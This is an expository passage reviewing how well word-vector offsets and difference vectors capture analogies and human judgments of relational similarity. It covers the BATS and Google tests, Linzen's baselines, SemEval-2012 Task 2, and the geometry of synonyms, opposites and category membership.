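The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) covers a wider range of relations. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) chose 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, divided into four groups of ten relations: inflection (forms of the same word), word formation (new words made with prefixes and suffixes), dictionary relations, and knowledge of the world. They took most of the dictionary pairs from the SemEval relation norms and accepted several answers where possible, so both *mammal* and *canine*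 are correct categories for *dog*. GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google set scored 28.5% on BATS.

Drozd and colleagues, working with the same test, give the accuracy by group. The last column is for the cosine between difference vectors.

| Group | Example | GloVe, offset rule | Skip-gram, offset rule | Skip-gram, difference vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student:students | 59.9% | 61.0% | 14.9% |
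| World knowledge | Athens:Greece | 31.5% | 26.5% | 12.4% |
| Dictionary relations | car:engine | 10.9% | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| Word formation | create:recreate | 10.2% | 11.2% | 0.8% |

Accuracy varies a lot among the relations in the dictionary group. Gladkova and colleagues report results for every relation, using vectors they made by compressing a table of co-occurrence counts, and say that GloVe had the same overall pattern of easy and hard relations. Opposites like up:down were the easiest in the group, at 33%. Opposites that allow degrees, like clean:dirty, reached 19%, exact synonyms 16%, categories of animals 10%, parts and wholes 3%, and members of groups, such as player:team, 0%. By comparison, capitals reached 77%.

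The vectors contain more information than the offset rule retrieves. Drozd and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the kind of word that can be an answer, such as capital cities, then looked for a word in that class close to C. This raised skip-gram's accuracy from 11.2% to 45.6% on word formation and from 61.0% to 87.2% on inflection. Accuracy on dictionary relations rose only from 9.1% to 15.4%, probably because synonyms in general do not form a class of words. The method also partly avoids using the relation itself, since it can choose *Paris* because it is a capital and close to *France*, without any information that it is the capital of France.

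These scores date from 2013 to 2017. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) tested eleven sets of vectors on BATS and found that those from two large commercial language models, ADA and PaLM, scored higher than the older ones, though word2vec and GloVe often still ranked above vectors from open-source language models. Current language models can also complete an analogy from a written prompt, without the user doing any vector arithmetic, as six did in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026).

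### Letting the question words back in

The offset rule barely works unless A, B and C are excluded as possible answers. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) kept all three as candidates when he ran skip-gram on the Google set. The word nearest to B − A + C was C itself in 93% of cases and B in another 5%. For example, *king* − *man* + *woman* is usually closest to *king*. The difference between A and B is normally so small, compared with the distances between words, that adding it to C leaves the result closest to C.

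Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, also tested GloVe on BATS without excluding the question words from the possible answers. Vector arithmetic's overall accuracy fell from 26.1% to 6.0%. Its accuracy on inflection, the strongest group, fell from 59.5% to 10.5%, and on word formation from 8.2% to 0.3%. The classifier method scored about the same with the exclusion (44.3%) as without it (44.7%), so the drop is specific to the arithmetic.

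Linzen acknowledges that a person would not answer *king* either. But if the program succeeds because somebody added this common sense by hand, its success is weaker evidence about the layout of the space.

Excluding the question's own words also makes some correct answers impossible. After snow:white::sugar:?, the program cannot return *white*. Rogers and colleagues traced a drop in accuracy to such questions. GloVe got only 10.0% right when the second and fourth words were nearly identical, although accuracy otherwise tended to rise with the similarity of those two words. The same restriction rules out *doctor* as the answer to man:doctor::woman:?. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) argue that the way people implemented and used analogies may have exaggerated some biases in word vectors and perhaps hidden others.

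### Linzen's baselines

If the point the program computes is close to C, then perhaps the nearest neighbour of C is often the right answer and the offset contributes little. Linzen tested this with rules that drop or reverse part of the calculation. One, C:D similarity, returns the word closest to C. Another ignores A and returns the word closest to B + C. A third subtracts the offset instead of adding it, computing C − (B − A). All of them still exclude the three question words.

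Linzen used three sets of skip-gram vectors that differed in how many words on either side counted as context. The table gives their average accuracies over the Google relations. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the margins he reports.

| Context window | Offset rule | Ignoring A | C:D similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 words | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 words | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

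The offset rule beat the baselines in every category, so the offset does contribute something, but how much depends on the relation. For plural nouns, with the five-word window, C:D similarity alone scored 0.70, since *bananas*, for example, is the nearest word to *banana*. Even the backwards offset scored 0.45, and Rogers and colleagues put the gain from the proper offset for these nouns at only about 10 points. The baselines did poorly on superlatives such as *bad* to *worst*, so the offset rule's success there is more convincing.

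Subtracting the baselines also changes the ranking of the three sets of vectors. The vectors from the two-word window had the lowest accuracy on the Google set but the largest margin over the baseline, so by Linzen's reasoning they give the best evidence for consistent offsets.

Linzen's other check was to reverse the questions. If the offset from *debug* to *debugging* is the same as from *scream* to *screaming*, the reverse offsets are also the same, and accuracy should not change. It fell by 0.11 on average. Accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.17 for American cities and states, and from 0.90 to 0.53 for capitals of common countries.

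The result for states is easy to explain, since many cities share one state and their offsets can't all be equal. That explanation doesn't work for capitals, because each country has only one. But the neighbourhood of C changes with the direction of the analogy, and the word a program has to find may have few competitors there in one direction and many in the other. Consistent with this, the change in the offset rule's accuracy after reversal correlated at 0.72, across categories, with the change in the accuracy of C:D similarity.

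### How far away the answer is

Rogers and colleagues studied the same problem by sorting the BATS questions according to the cosine between C and D. With word2vec, accuracy was 1.9% when that cosine lay between 0.3 and 0.4, 27.2% between 0.5 and 0.6, and 78.1% between 0.7 and 0.8. GloVe's accuracy over the same ranges was 12.1%, 29.7% and 77.3%. Word2vec answered 58.3% of questions correctly when C was among the ten nearest neighbours of D, and 2.2% when C was more than 90 places down the list. The multiplying rule and the classifier method showed the same trend.

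Questions with a high cosine between C and D are mostly about inflection, where the offsets may also be more regular, so sorting questions by that cosine doesn't prove that closeness alone explains the results. Linzen's baselines better separate the effect of closeness from that of regular offsets.

In a small example from the same paper, Rogers and colleagues asked for the word that relates to *marry* as *reacquire* relates to *acquire*, then repeated the question with nine other verbs that take *re-*. The correct answer is always *remarry*, so its distance from *marry* stays fixed. Only apply:reapply produced this answer. Acquire:reacquire gave *fiancée*, tell:retell gave *betrothed*, and most of the others gave *marries* or *marrying*. The failures must therefore come from the offsets, which differ from verb to verb even though the prefix adds nearly the same meaning.

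Rogers and colleagues conclude that an analogy score measures how closely a word-vector space happens to place words linked by the relation the test's makers chose. Each word is related to many others in different ways, and they can't all be its closest neighbours. Most models do well on inflection because forms of the same word appear in similar contexts.

### Accuracy and human judgment

The answer keys contain no judgments of how similar two relations are, so accuracy on these tests does not measure agreement with such judgments. Gladkova and colleagues compiled BATS largely from existing word lists, dictionaries and Wikipedia. The workers who supplied Köper and colleagues' pairs named words related to a single word and never compared one pair with another. Some later tests, such as the UCLA Verbal Analogy Test, come with human answers.

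People would often disagree with the answer key. For trout:river::lion:?, Rogers and colleagues think that *den*, *savanna*, *cage* and *zoo* are all valid to some degree. *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain* (Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier, 2017) gives the example apricot:stone::trumpet:mouthpiece, where *valves* would fit as well because they are also part of a trumpet.

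Accepting several correct answers doesn't raise accuracy much. Newman-Griffis and colleagues wrote 61,250 questions on 25 medical relations and scored five sets of vectors, first accepting one answer per question and then accepting all valid answers. Average accuracy was 10% or 11% with one accepted answer and between 10% and 12% with all valid answers. The low scores on hard relations are therefore not mainly due to accepting only one answer.

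Scoring answers as right or wrong is also too coarse for relational similarity, which comes in degrees. The Google set treats brother:sister and husband:wife as the same relation. Both pairs go from male to female, but one pair are siblings and the other are married, and a person rating their similarity would probably notice. A program that answers *wife* is marked correct whether its difference vectors for the two pairs are nearly identical or only vaguely alike. It could answer every question correctly and still rank the similarity of relations very differently from people.

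The choice of relations also limits these tests. The Google set is mostly grammar and geography, and half of BATS is grammar. A good score on plurals and capital cities predicts little about performance on relations such as joke:laughter or siren:danger.

Low scores need the same caution. To get a synonym question right, a program must rank one word above several hundred thousand others, whereas a person rating car:auto against another pair sees all four words. Drozd and colleagues' 0.8% score for difference vectors on dictionary relations mostly reflects this search, so we can't use it to judge how well the same measure would agree with people who see both pairs.

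## Human ratings of relational similarity

Difference vectors match human judgments of complete word pairs well for some relation types and not at all for others. The evidence comes from the SemEval typicality scores and the relational similarity ratings that Chen and colleagues later collected.

### The SemEval contest

The typicality scores come from people's choices of the best and worst examples of a relation among four pairs, such as weapon:spear, bird:swan, automobile:van and hair:brown for "Y is a kind of X". A pair's score is positive if people chose it as best more often than as worst. In *SemEval-2012 Task 2*, Jurgens, Mohammad and colleagues (2012) give scores for the relation "X is made from a collection of Y". Bouquet:flower scored 51.7, army:soldiers 50.0 and herd:cow 23.6, while beach:sand (−7.5) and garden:plot (−32.8) were poor examples.

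Each program in the contest scored the pairs, and the organisers compared its scores with people's using two measures. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when the program and people put the pairs of a subtype in the same order, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Best-worst accuracy is the percentage of choices in the four-pair questions on which the program agreed with people.

Teams from three universities entered six programs. The scores below come from the Association for Computational Linguistics' list of results, *SemEval-2012 Task 2 (State of the art)*, and include methods from the following year.

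| Method | Rank correlation | Best-worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.018 | 31.2% |
| PMI of the two words | 0.112 | 33.9% |
| Best contest entry (2012) | 0.229 | 39.4% |
| Difference vectors (2013) | 0.275 | 41.8% |
| Five models combined (2013) | 0.353 | 45.2% |
| SuperSim, a supervised system (2013) | 0.408 | 47.2% |

The PMI method is a useful baseline because it ignores the relation, so car:engine gets the same score whether the relation is whole and part or cause and effect. Four of the six entries had a lower rank correlation than PMI, and a fifth was only slightly higher. The best entry, from the University of Texas at Dallas, used the phrases that occur between the two words of a pair in ordinary text, since a phrase like "X such as Y" is good evidence that Y is a kind of X.

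Difference vectors did better than all six entries, even though their training included no information about relations. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, who reported the result, described only the vector offset method in their paper. Levy and Goldberg confirmed, by rerunning the test and writing to Mikolov and his co-authors, that the three had instead compared the directions of the difference vectors for this task.

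Zhila, Yih and colleagues (2013), in *Combining Heterogeneous Models for Measuring Relational Similarity*, computed the cosine between a pair's difference vector and that of each model example of the relation, then averaged the results. The rank correlation was about 18% higher than with the offset rule. They attribute the gain to the offset rule's greater emphasis on how similar the third and fourth words are, which helps with grammar but not with relations of meaning. Levy and Goldberg found a similar advantage with word2vec. Their explanation is that the SemEval pairs already consist of related words, so mostly direction remains to be judged. Their uncompressed tables of co-occurrence strengths did as well as word2vec, at 45.2%.

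The match with human ratings depended on the choice of vectors. On the ten training subtypes, Zhila and colleagues got a rank correlation of 0.221 using 640-entry vectors from a recurrent neural network, but only 0.102 using vectors of the same length from latent semantic analysis of the same text. Lengthening the network's vectors from 80 entries to 1,600 raised the correlation from 0.168 to 0.234.

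A rank correlation of 0.275 is still low. The order the vectors produce accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the order people produced. Some of the shortfall comes from the vectors rather than from noise in the human scores, because other methods predicted the scores better. Zhila and colleagues reached 0.353 by combining difference vectors with a model of the phrases between words and three models for particular relations. For the Taxonomic subtype alone (flower:tulip), Probase, a large database that records which things are kinds of others, reached 0.642. It probably had an easier task, since its builders designed it to record this relation.

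### What typicality leaves out

Some of the shortfall may also arise because, as Chen and colleagues objected, typicality is not the same as relational similarity. Among the collection pairs, army:soldiers and troop:soldier have practically the same relation, but their scores are 50.0 and 21.1. Much of the gap must come from something other than the relation, perhaps that *army* is the more familiar word. A program that judged the two relations nearly identical would score lower for it.

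The scores also don't measure how similar the pairs are to one another. Beach:sand scored low, presumably because sand is a mass and not a set of members. Lawn:grass would probably score low for the same reason, but most people would find the two pairs very similar.

Popov, Pavlova and Hristova (2020), in *The Internal Structure of Semantic Relations*, measured typicality and relational similarity separately. They showed 79 Bulgarian speakers two examples of each of 58 relations, such as nurse:hospital and waiter:restaurant, and asked for more pairs of the same kind. The number of people who produce a pair is a common proxy for its typicality. For 35 of the relations, a separate group of 52 volunteers then saw one pair as a reference and ranked three others by how similar their relations were to that of the reference pair.

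Relational similarity correlated at .44 with how often people came up with a pair, so it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in that frequency. The true correlation is probably somewhat stronger, because ranking only three pairs is a coarse measurement. The SemEval scores come from best-worst choices rather than such counts, so .44 is only a rough guide to them. Still, it suggests that a program could measure relational similarity quite well but do only moderately well on typicality.

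### The rating experiment

Chen and colleagues first published their rating experiment in 2017, and Peterson and colleagues reported it again in 2020 with a check on how consistent the raters were.

The researchers chose one subtype for each of the ten relation types, such as Agent:Instrument (soldier:gun) for CASE RELATIONS, and drew 30 of its word pairs at random from the SemEval norms. Thirty pairs give 435 possible comparisons, so the ten subtypes give 4,350. They added 925 comparisons between different subtypes of one type and 925 between different types, for a total of 6,200. The added comparisons were meant to give raters some clearly dissimilar relations so that they would use the whole scale.

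Chen and colleagues recruited 823 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each comparison, raters saw two word pairs side by side and rated how similar the relations were, from 1 (extremely different) to 7 (extremely similar). Five times during the session, they also had to say whether two words were the same or different. Chen and colleagues excluded the 158 people who failed two or more of these checks. The remaining 665 rated 100 comparisons each, an average of about 10.7 ratings per comparison.

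The instructions gave kitten:cat and chick:chicken as an example of similar relations, and chick:chicken and hen:rooster as an example of dissimilar ones. The similar pairs involve two different species, while the dissimilar pairs are all about poultry, so the examples should have discouraged people from rating how alike the words were.

The table gives the results, with an example of each kind of comparison. The examples are only illustrations.

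| Comparison | Example | Number | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subtype | car:engine and face:nose | 4,350 | 5.01 | 1.98 |
| Same type, different subtypes | car:engine and forest:tree | 925 | 4.02 | 2.14 |
| Different types | car:engine and flower:tulip | 925 | 2.70 | 1.93 |

The average ratings fall in the order the taxonomy predicts, but they don't reach the ends of the 1-to-7 scale. Two pairs from the same subtype averaged about 5, and two pairs from different types averaged well over 1. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the kind of comparison accounts for only about 15% of the variance in the ratings. The rest comes from both disagreement between raters and real differences among comparisons of the same kind.

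### Fit by relation type

For each comparison, Chen and colleagues computed the cosine similarity and the Euclidean measure between the two difference vectors. They did this with word2vec vectors trained on Google News and again with GloVe vectors trained on a large web crawl, each with 300 entries. They then correlated these values with the average human ratings, separately for each relation type. They presented the correlations in a bar chart and described the main differences in the text.

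Cosine similarity fit best on CASE RELATIONS (farmer:tractor, conductor:baton) and failed completely on SIMILAR (car:auto), CONTRAST (old:young) and NON-ATTRIBUTE (fire:cold). The Euclidean measure did very well on SPACE-TIME (library:book). It also improved the fit on CONTRAST and NON-ATTRIBUTE, though both remained worse than most other types, and it brought no comparable improvement on SIMILAR.

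Chen and colleagues had partly expected this from plots of the word2vec vectors. For each of 20 subtypes, they reduced the vectors to two dimensions and drew a line from the first word of each pair to the second. The lines for Agent:Instrument were nearly parallel, but many other subtypes showed no clear pattern.

If all 30 difference vectors pointed in exactly the same direction, though, every cosine would be 1, and the cosines could not predict which comparisons people rate higher. The high correlation on CASE RELATIONS therefore means that the cosines varied and that people's ratings varied with them. Weak examples probably contributed to this variation. Chen and colleagues drew the pairs at random from everything that people had suggested, so some must have been poor instances of the relation. Such a pair would get low ratings against most of the other 29, and its difference vector might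 well point in a different direction.

The gains from the Euclidean measure also need careful interpretation, because it is sensitive to length. Two difference vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other are 1.41 apart, so the measure is −0.41. Two vectors of length 3 with a cosine of 0.8 are 1.90 apart, which gives −0.90. The measure thus ranks two short, unrelated vectors as more alike than two long ones that point in similar directions. An improvement on CONTRAST or NON-ATTRIBUTE could mean only that people gave higher ratings when the two words of each pair lay close together, which would not be evidence that opposites share a direction.

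Differences in how much raters agreed did not appear to explain why some relation types fit well and others badly. Strong disagreement about a type would leave nothing consistent to predict, so Peterson and colleagues measured the reliability of each type's ratings in 2020. They randomly split the ratings for each type into two halves and correlated the averages of the two halves, repeating this 1,000 times.

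A measure could correlate with the average of all the ratings more strongly than the two halves correlate with each other, because each half contains only about five ratings per comparison and the full average is more stable. If the halves correlated at .60, for example, the full average would have a reliability of .75, and a perfect measure would be expected to correlate with it at about .87.

### Limits of the design

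Chen and colleagues calculated the correlations for one relation type at a time. This left out the easiest comparisons, the 925 between types, which had by far the lowest ratings. On average, more than four fifths of the comparisons behind each correlation came from a single subtype. The correlations therefore measure how well difference vectors predict small differences among, say, cases of a cause and its effect, not whether the vectors can distinguish joke:laughter from car:engine.

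A narrow range of this kind lowers correlations. Suppose a measure correlates at .60 with ratings over a wide range of comparisons. In a subset where the measure varies half as much but is otherwise just as accurate, the correlation falls to about .35. So a measure can correlate modestly with ratings within one type and still fit relations in general much better. It is hard to tell from the published figures how much narrower the range really was. The standard deviation within subtypes (1.98) is not much smaller than the overall one (2.17), but both include disagreement between raters, which can hide a large difference in the range of average ratings.

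The small number of ratings has a similar effect. With about 10.7 ratings per comparison and a standard deviation near 2, a comparison's average rating could easily be wrong by half a point. Such errors matter more when most comparisons in a type have similar true values.

These two problems make the fit look worse than it is, but they affect all ten types, so they do not easily explain why cosine succeeded on CASE RELATIONS and failed completely on SIMILAR. They could if people gave nearly the same rating to every comparison between synonym pairs, since the remaining variation would then be mostly noise. But that noise would also have lowered the reliability of the SIMILAR ratings, and reliability did not appear to account for the pattern.

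Statistical significance is a poor guide here. Each type contributed roughly 530 comparisons, and with that many independent observations, a correlation of only about .09 is significant at the .05 level. But the comparisons were not independent, because each of the 30 word pairs in a subtype appeared in 29 of them. One unusual pair can shift many comparisons, and a different random draw of 30 pairs might have changed some of the correlations noticeably.

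The relation types are also broader than what the experiment mostly tested, since ten of the 79 subtypes supplied most of the data. The subtype for SPACE-TIME was Location:Item, so the good fit there is little evidence about ocean:coast, which belongs to the same type but describes two places next to each other. Likewise, the result for CASE RELATIONS is mainly about people and their tools, although that type also includes plow:earth, which pairs an action with the thing acted on.

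Word similarity may account for some of the good fits. If the first words of two pairs lie close together, and the second words do too, then the difference vectors must also be close. For example, soldier:gun and hunter:rifle would score as alike even if the vectors contained no information about who uses what. Word similarity may also influence people's judgments. The volunteers in the study by Popov and colleagues ranked the same pairs by how similar the words were, and those rankings correlated at .60 (Kendall's tau) with the rankings by relation. Popov and colleagues could not determine whether the words influenced people's judgments of the relations or whether pairs with similar relations tend to contain similar words. Linzen's baselines for analogy tests suggest measuring how well the similarities between single words predict the ratings, then seeing what the difference vectors add.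 The experiment's published results include no such comparison.

More ratings per person would help with several of these problems. In *Individual Differences in Judging Similarity Between Semantic Relations*, Ichien, Lu and Holyoak adapted a multi-arrangement task that other researchers had used for single words and objects, to collect judgments of relational similarity more efficiently. In these tasks, people place many items on a screen so that similar ones are close together, and each placement provides many comparisons.

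Chen and colleagues tested only two sets of vectors, both pretrained, and vectors with other lengths or context windows might fit better on some types of relation. Other researchers have since used the same ratings to test models that learn relations from examples. In 2017 Chen and colleagues left open whether the uneven fit came from the vectors or from the people. Peterson and colleagues later suggested that people may use different strategies to compare different relations, and that the parallelogram rule may correspond to only one of them.

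## Why similarity, contrast and category membership fit differently

In Chen and colleagues' ratings, cosine similarity failed completely on SIMILAR, CONTRAST and NON-ATTRIBUTE. Geometry alone predicts the first two failures, because synonymy and opposition hold equally in both directions and the direction of a difference vector cannot represent such a relation. NON-ATTRIBUTE (fire:cold) needs another explanation, because its words can't be swapped. Category membership has a clear direction, but it has a different problem.

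### Word order in symmetric relations

Most people would say that car:auto and auto:car have the same relation, synonymy. The difference vector for car:auto is *auto* − *car*, and the one for auto:car is *car* − *auto*, which is the same vector multiplied by −1. The cosine between them is therefore −1, the lowest possible value, however good the word vectors are.

The order of the words in a synonym pair is mostly arbitrary. If the cosine between the difference vectors of two such pairs is c, swapping the words in one pair changes it to −c. When the order of each pair is random, c and −c are equally likely, so the expected cosine is zero, even if all the difference vectors lie along one line.

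The same argument applies to the correlation with human ratings. Swapping the words in one of two synonym pairs should hardly change how people rate the comparison, but it changes the sign of the cosine. About half of the comparisons that people rate at 6 would then have a positive cosine and half a negative one, and the same would be true of those they rate at 3. The expected correlation is zero, which fits the failure on SIMILAR.

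The model examples of synonymy in the SemEval norms have no consistent word order. Car:auto and buy:purchase put the more common word first, while rapid:quick puts it second. Opposites are a little more regular, since English speakers tend to put *happy* before *sad* and *love* before *hate*. If the people who supplied the pairs followed such habits, the cosines for CONTRAST may not average exactly zero.

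Taking the absolute value of the cosine would remove the effect of word order. Chen and colleagues tested only the plain cosine and the Euclidean measure, so it isn't clear how much this would help.

Other researchers have avoided the problem by leaving out symmetric relations. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, tested difference vectors on 15 relations and required each to have a fixed direction, which excluded synonymy. They also excluded word similarity in general because, in their view, similar words have no common content that a difference vector's direction or length could capture, except that the difference should be small.

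### Synonyms as short differences

Peterson and colleagues also suggest that a short difference vector, whatever its direction, best represents SIMILAR, and they find an alternative hard to imagine. In a perfect space, two exact synonyms would be the same point, so their difference vector would be zero and its cosine with any other vector would be undefined. For near-synonyms, the direction of the difference vector reflects leftovers such as formality, spelling or noise. Better word vectors might therefore make the cosine less informative about synonyms.

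The Euclidean measure ought to do better, because it depends on length. For two difference vectors r1 and r2,

|r1 − r2|² = |r1|² + |r2|² − 2 (r1 · r2)

The squared Euclidean distance between two pairs' difference vectors is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product. Swapping the words of one pair changes only the sign of the dot product, so averaging over word orders leaves just the sum of the squared lengths. On this average, two short vectors always count as similar. Yet the Euclidean measure still fit SIMILAR poorly, which counts somewhat against the idea that synonyms differ by a short vector.

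One possible reason is that the measure rates relations as more similar when their difference vectors are short, not when they are equal in length. Suppose four pairs of similar words have difference vectors at right angles to one another. Two pairs are close synonyms with difference vectors of length 0.4, and two are looser matches with difference vectors of length 1.

| Comparison | Straight-line distance | Difference in length |
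|---|---|---|
| Two close pairs | 0.57 | 0 |
| One close, one loose | 1.08 | 0.6 |
| Two loose pairs | 1.41 | 0 |

A person might well find the two loose pairs alike, because the words in one are about as similar as the words in the other. The Euclidean measure ranks that comparison last, but a rule that compared only the lengths of the difference vectors would rank it level with the comparison of the two close pairs. If Peterson and colleagues are right about synonyms, such a rule would test their idea more fairly than the Euclidean measure does.

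Besides synonymy, the SIMILAR type includes a subtype called Dimensional Similarity, with pairs such as simmer:boil and stream:river. The words in these pairs also lie close together, so their difference vectors are short. However, a river is a larger stream, so the relation has a direction that car:auto lacks. People could reasonably give a low rating to a comparison between simmer:boil and car:auto, but the lengths of the difference vectors would not reflect this.

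The length of the difference vector is also a noisy sign of synonymy. Unless they are rescaled, word2vec vectors differ in length, partly according to how common the words are. If the vectors for *car* and *auto* point the same way but have lengths of 3 and 2, their difference vector has a length of 1 even though their cosine is 1.

### Opposites and denied attributes

Opposites lie close together as well. Water, weather and soup can all be hot or cold, so the two words share most of their neighbours in text. This is why the vectors tested by Köper and colleagues so often returned a synonym when the question called for an antonym. A short difference vector may thus belong to a synonym pair or to a pair of opposites, and length can't separate the two. (Researchers have used extra training on labelled examples to pull them apart.)

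The problem also affects comparisons with ratings of single pairs. In *Investigating the Extent to which Distributional Semantics Models Capture a Broad Range*, Brown, Yee and colleagues used two collections of similarity ratings for verbs. Raters for both collections were told to give antonyms low scores, but a model that works only from text can't be given that instruction. Brown and colleagues removed the antonyms before comparing the models with people, which cut one collection from 222 verb pairs to 192.

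Opposites have a second problem that synonyms lack. In a space with one dimension each for age, mood and texture, old:young might be a step of (−2, 0, 0), happy:sad (0, −2, 0) and smooth:rough (0, 0, −2). The cosine between any two of these steps is zero, and all three are equally far apart. Yet people see the same relation in each pair, because the two words differ sharply in one respect and agree in the rest. That relation depends on how concentrated the difference is, not on its direction.

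Narrower kinds of contrast do seem to have directions. Vylomova and colleagues summarise a 2013 study in which Márton Makrai and co-workers sorted antonym pairs into classes such as quality, time, gender and distance. In about two thirds of the classes, the difference vectors were significantly more alike than expected by chance. So the difference vector from *old* to *young* may well resemble the one from *ancient* to *modern*, though not the one from *happy* to *sad*.

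Another distance measure might detect concentration. Peterson and colleagues propose searching among the Minkowski distances, which include the ordinary straight-line distance and the city-block distance, the sum of the differences along each axis. A step with a straight-line length of 1 has a city-block length of 1 if it follows a single axis, and 2 if it is spread evenly over four axes. Comparing a step's straight-line and city-block lengths would therefore identify steps along a single axis.

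But the individual axes of word2vec and GloVe have no particular meaning. Rotating all the word and context vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the training objective is the same whether or not an axis matches age or temperature. Someone would have to find the meaningful axes first. Peterson and colleagues also mention rescaling the features or learning a measure from the ratings, and either might identify those axes.

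NON-ATTRIBUTE fits poorly for some reason other than symmetry. Its pairs, such as harmony:discordant and bulwark:flimsy, always run from a noun to an adjective, so their difference vectors should share at least that shift. But the vectors for opposite adjectives can lie close together. The pair fire:cold belongs to the relation because fires are not cold, yet the vector for *cold* is near the vector for *hot*. If *fire* is at (0, 0), *hot* at (3, 0.5) and *cold* at (3, −0.5), the cosine between fire:hot and fire:cold is 0.95, so the difference vector hardly distinguishes an attribute from its denial. If people's ratings depended on how flatly the adjective contradicts the noun, the cosines would predict them poorly. This explanation is a guess, since the experiment did not test why the fit was poor.

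### Category membership

Flower:tulip has a fixed order, so the argument about arbitrary word order does not apply. But part of each difference reflects the domain, in this case flowers. Suppose the three coordinates stand for contexts typical of the general word *flower*, of the general word *bird*, and of particular kinds of thing. The step from *flower* to *tulip* is (−1, 0, 1) and the step from *bird* to *robin* is (0, −1, 1). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5. In this example, flower:tulip and flower:rose have a cosine of 1.

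If the domain part is twice as large, the steps become (−2, 0, 1) and (0, −2, 1), and their cosine drops to 0.2. Averaging over many domains reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the original example, the step from *flower* to *tulip* has a cosine of 0.67 with the average step over ten other domains. Averaging over infinitely many domains would raise this only to 0.71, because the step from *flower* to *tulip* still contains its flower part.

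A person comparing flower:tulip with bird:robin can ignore the change of subject, but that change affects the cosine. Within a set of category pairs, much of the variation in cosine would therefore reflect which pairs share a domain, and this affects how well it matches human judgments.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that real vectors behave like the toy case. In a 2014 study described by Vylomova and colleagues, Ruiji Fu and co-workers clustered words by topic and found that the difference vectors for category membership broke down into finer relations. In a broader test, Vylomova and colleagues collected 12,458 word pairs covering their 15 relations and had a program cluster the difference vectors without any information about the relations. If a relation is a single offset, its pairs should fall in the same cluster.

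The table shows how scattered some of the relations were with word2vec vectors. Zero means that all of a relation's word pairs fell into one cluster.

| Relation | Example | Pairs | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | year:years | 100 | 0.07 |
| Collective nouns | army:ants | 257 | 0.21 |
| Parts | airplane:cockpit | 2,825 | 0.40 |
| Category membership | animal:dog | 1,173 | 0.44 |
| Cause or purpose | cook:eat | 249 | 0.47 |
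| Characteristic quality or action | cloud:rain | 71 | 0.49 |

The scores make relations with many pairs look less scattered than they are, because each score is divided by the logarithm of the number of pairs. If the program, which tried between 10 and 80 clusters, had spread the 1,173 category pairs evenly over 50, they would have scored only about 0.55, so their score of 0.44 is not far from complete scatter. In two other relations, the subject of the words outweighed the relation between them. The pairs of parts and wholes split into separate clusters for weapons, dwellings and vehicles, and the collective nouns were grouped in a large mixed cluster of pairs whose second word named an animal.

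### What a classifier can learn from category pairs

Supervised training gave much better results. Vylomova and colleagues trained a linear classifier to sort difference vectors into nine relations. For category membership, its F-score, which combines precision (the share of its answers that were right) and recall (the share of true cases it found), was 0.93. A baseline that labelled each cluster with its most common relation scored 0.60. So the vectors do contain some consistent information about category membership.

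But the classifier may not be judging whether the two words belong together. A linear classifier multiplies the difference vector by a list of weights u, and the score for flower:tulip is

u · (tulip − flower) = u · tulip − u · flower

plus a constant. That is one score for how much *tulip* looks like a member and another for how much *flower* looks like a category. Now compare the two correct pairs, flower:tulip and bird:robin, with the two wrong ones, flower:robin and bird:tulip. The same four words enter with the same signs, so the two correct scores add up to exactly the same total as the two wrong scores. If both correct pairs pass the threshold, at least one of the wrong pairs must pass as well.

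The nine-relation test contained no pairs like flower:robin, so a score of 0.93 was possible without solving this problem. Vylomova and colleagues then used more flexible classifiers, one per relation, and mixed in random word pairs. Category membership stayed at 0.93, but precision for parts and wholes fell to 0.13. The classifier for past tenses accepted turn:took, whose words have the right grammatical forms but come from different verbs.

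To make the classifiers stricter, they added two kinds of wrong example to the training. One was a correct pair with its words reversed, and the other was a correct pair with its second word replaced by one from another pair of the same relation. Precision for parts and wholes rose to 0.95. For category membership, precision rose from 0.95 to 0.99 and recall fell from 0.92 to 0.84. (The reversed pairs would make no sense as wrong examples of synonymy, since auto:car is as good as car:auto.)

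The classifiers may also memorise words. Animal:cat, animal:dog and animal:pig all begin with *animal*, so a classifier can do well by accepting any pair that begins with it. Omer Levy and another group of co-authors reported this effect for category membership in 2015. To check for it, Vylomova and colleagues split the vocabulary so that no word occurred in both training and testing, then added random pairs up to five times the size of the original test set. The ordinary classifiers rapidly lost precision. The classifiers trained on wrong examples lost little precision but found far fewer of the true pairs.

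The results support a weak version of the offset for category membership. The offsets share a component, which probably has much to do with how general words differ from specific ones. The high scores overstate this component, because recognising a typical category word is enough to get many answers right.

### Hierarchies in flat and curved spaces

Category membership is also transitive, so a constant nonzero offset cannot represent it. If *flower* lies at *tulip* + r and *plant* lies at *flower* + r, then *plant* lies at *tulip* + 2r. But a tulip is also a plant, so *plant* should lie at *tulip* + r. Both can be true only if r is zero. The offsets r and 2r have the same direction, so their cosine is 1, but the Euclidean measure would treat tulip:flower and tulip:plant as different. A constant offset would also put *tulip* and *rose* at the same point, because both would have to lie at *flower*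 − r.

Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, measured the size of this problem. They used the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a hand-built database that records which things are kinds of others, and included indirect links, such as tulip to plant. They fitted a point to each noun in three ways. The first kept linked nouns close together in ordinary flat space. The second added one learned offset r, the same for every link, so that *flower* should lie near *tulip* + r. The third used hyperbolic space, a kind of curved space.

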